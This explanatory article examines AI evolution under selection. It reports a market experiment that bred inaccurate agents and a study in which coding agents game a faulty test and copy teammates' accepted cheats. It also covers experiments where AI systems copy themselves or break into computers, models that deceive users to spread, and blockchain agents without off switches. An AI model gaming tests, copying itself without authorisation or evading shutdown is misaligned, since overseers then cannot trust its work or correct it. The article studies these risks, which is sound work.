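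Breeding can still go wrong because, as Müller and colleagues point out, people will have to judge complex AI systems by how they behave, and tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. A trial of 10,000 tasks would have about a 10 percent chance of revealing the problem, but 10 million tasks in use would produce about 100 disasters.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders also judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years, without understanding genetics. This is true, but dogs differ from one another, so one that bites is a local problem, whereas a flaw in an AI model is present in every copy of it.

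Deceiving people could help a deployed language model spread. If customers prefer a model that flatters them, its developer may sell more of it and train the next one to behave similarly, even if the model has no desire to spread. So Boudry goes too far when he also argues that a deployed model gains nothing by deceiving people because its future spread does not depend on doing so.

His claim that today's systems lack an animal's drive to stay alive is better supported. Fortune (2026) reported on simulated societies of AI agents that were meant to run for 15 days. The society built on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini recorded only two crimes but ended after seven days because the agents neglected their own survival. Natural selection would quickly remove such agents from a wild population, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how the agents that replaced them would behave.

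Both sides fear AI evolution that nobody controls, so their dispute gives little reassurance to people who have already lost control. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reporting proposals by Müller and his co-authors, calls for human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

Domestic animals can also go wild. Hu and Fangting cite an estimate that free-ranging cats kill between 1.3 and 4 billion birds a year in the United States. The cats could do this without evolving new abilities, once they hunted where nobody restrained them.

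There are early signs that AI systems could escape in this way. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers to make unauthorised copies. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 700 agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Natural selection did not produce any of this behaviour, but a system that can get onto other people's computers depends less on humans to reproduce it.

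### A market that bred bad arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) directly observed selection among AI agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave twenty agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, and each received an altered copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents.

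Every answer earned 100 units. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another ignored mistakes but charged one unit for each token that an agent wrote. A third group had no payments, and the researchers replaced two agents at random in each round. The table shows averages over ten runs:

| | Correct at start | Correct at end | Tokens at start | Tokens at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
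| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents did not know how the market paid them and had no memory of earlier rounds, so none of them could have planned this. Starting with 1,000 units, an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that wrote 160 lost 60 a round and lasted until the seventeenth. Brief agents therefore had more time to leave descendants, and by the end, instructions in this market included "Silence is mandatory". The brief agents were bad at arithmetic because the model calculates better when it writes out its working.

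This was domestication in Boudry's sense, since people wrote the rules and did the copying. It still produced agents that were useless to anyone who needed a correct answer. Overfished zebrafish similarly became less bold and laid fewer eggs, even though researchers had selected them only for size.

The market with fines did better because it paid for the quality people wanted, and that quality is easy to check in arithmetic. The experiment used only one model and one kind of problem, and accuracy may have drifted upward even without selection, so the figures would not apply to a real market.

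### Cheating that spreads between agents

Behaviour can also spread without anyone replacing an agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents wrote programs to solve problems, and automatic tests checked the programs. One test was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

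In many of the experiments, agents could look at a shared record of their teammates' earlier work. What they saw there made an enormous difference:

| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted and later reversed by an audit | 68% |
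| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The comparison between accepted and rejected cheats is stronger, because Vaid also showed agents identical code and changed only the label.

Agents sometimes began cheating without an example. In teams with an empty record, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the agents' instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

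Vaid suggests that agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission, just as people are more likely to break a rule when others get away with it. The record also showed them how to cheat. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat might be the only working example the agents had. That would help explain why so many copied a cheat that the reviewer had rejected.

Vaid then set up 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent in each network that cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others.

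The cheating spread through the shared record of the agents' work. Vaid's agents all used released models that did not change during the experiments, so comparing each machine's software with a master copy, one of the defences against Ely and Szentes' machines, would not have caught it. Agents can learn how to cheat from a rejected program that stays in the record, whereas other bacteria do not learn this when a soybean starves a bad nodule.

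The habit was also easy to break in some conditions. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39 percent cheated. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Starting fresh agents might therefore stop an outbreak, as long as people can still start them.

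Warnings also reduced cheating. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. A warning was much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82 percent of agents then cheated despite the warning.

Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other researchers found an earlier Claude model more likely to copy cheats than one of OpenAI's, so the ranking may depend on the task. People might be safer relying on several different models than on one, unless the susceptible models also multiplied faster. All of Vaid's tasks involved programming and a faulty test, and nobody has shown that agents copy harmful treatment of people in the same way.

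### Profiting from a predictable program

In 2007 and 2008, two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, managed capture on a small scale. An American broker, Timber Hill, used a program to set prices for shares on the Oslo stock exchange. The traders noticed that the program changed its price by the same amount whether a trade was small or large.

Suppose a trader holds 1,000 shares that the program prices at 10 kroner. The trader buys ten more shares five times, and each purchase raises the program's price by 0.10 kroner. The trader can then sell everything to the program at about 10.50, for a profit of roughly 500 kroner. Larsen and Veiby exploited this weakness to make a few hundred thousand kroner between them on thinly traded shares.

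Once the trades came to light, prosecutors charged both men with market manipulation. An Oslo court convicted them in 2010, but Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012. The men had no control over the program, but they could profit from it because they could predict what it would do. Even if a court allows this kind of income, the program's owner can end it at any time by fixing the weakness.

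Spore.fun's agents had a similar weakness. Their wallets were public, so traders and automated programs could see when a new coin was coming and buy up the early supply. The developers responded by spreading the money over seven possible launches, and later by abandoning any launch that attracted suspicious buying. Hu and Rong report that these attacks and countermeasures took place within a single quarter.

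The agents' catchability, or how easily people could exploit them, had fallen within months, even though people had to notice the problem and write the patches. An AI system that could do both for itself might need only hours. People might keep finding new weaknesses, as traders do, but they would earn less from each one if the systems fixed it sooner. Most people don't have a trader's skills, and even skilled traders would find this an uncertain living.

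### Who could switch them off?

Someone could still have stopped each system described here. Dogariu and Pouwelse could end their simulation, Spore.fun's developers had a switch to shut it down, and Timber Hill could turn off its program. The experimenters could stop running their agents.

Hu and Fangting argue that some agents on blockchains have no off switch. A blockchain keeps its records and programs on thousands of independent computers, so even a program's author may be unable to withdraw it. In 2016, stopping one faulty program on the Ethereum blockchain required a disputed change to the whole network. If an agent's owner dies or loses the password, the agent can keep trading. If it runs out of money, it freezes, but anyone can restart it years later by sending it more.

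This is a plausible way for an AI system to become uncontrolled without escaping or rebelling. But the agent would still need to run its language model on computers that people own and supply with electricity. Hu and Fangting note that companies could freeze its money or refuse it service. Getting enough of them to act together would be difficult, as it would have been with the many owners of computers in Ray's reserve.

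People's ability to intervene also affects which AI systems can be observed. Developers withdraw systems that cause trouble and repair those they want to keep, so the systems that remain in use are partly a product of human choice. Their good behavior is therefore poor evidence of how AI systems would behave if people could not intervene.
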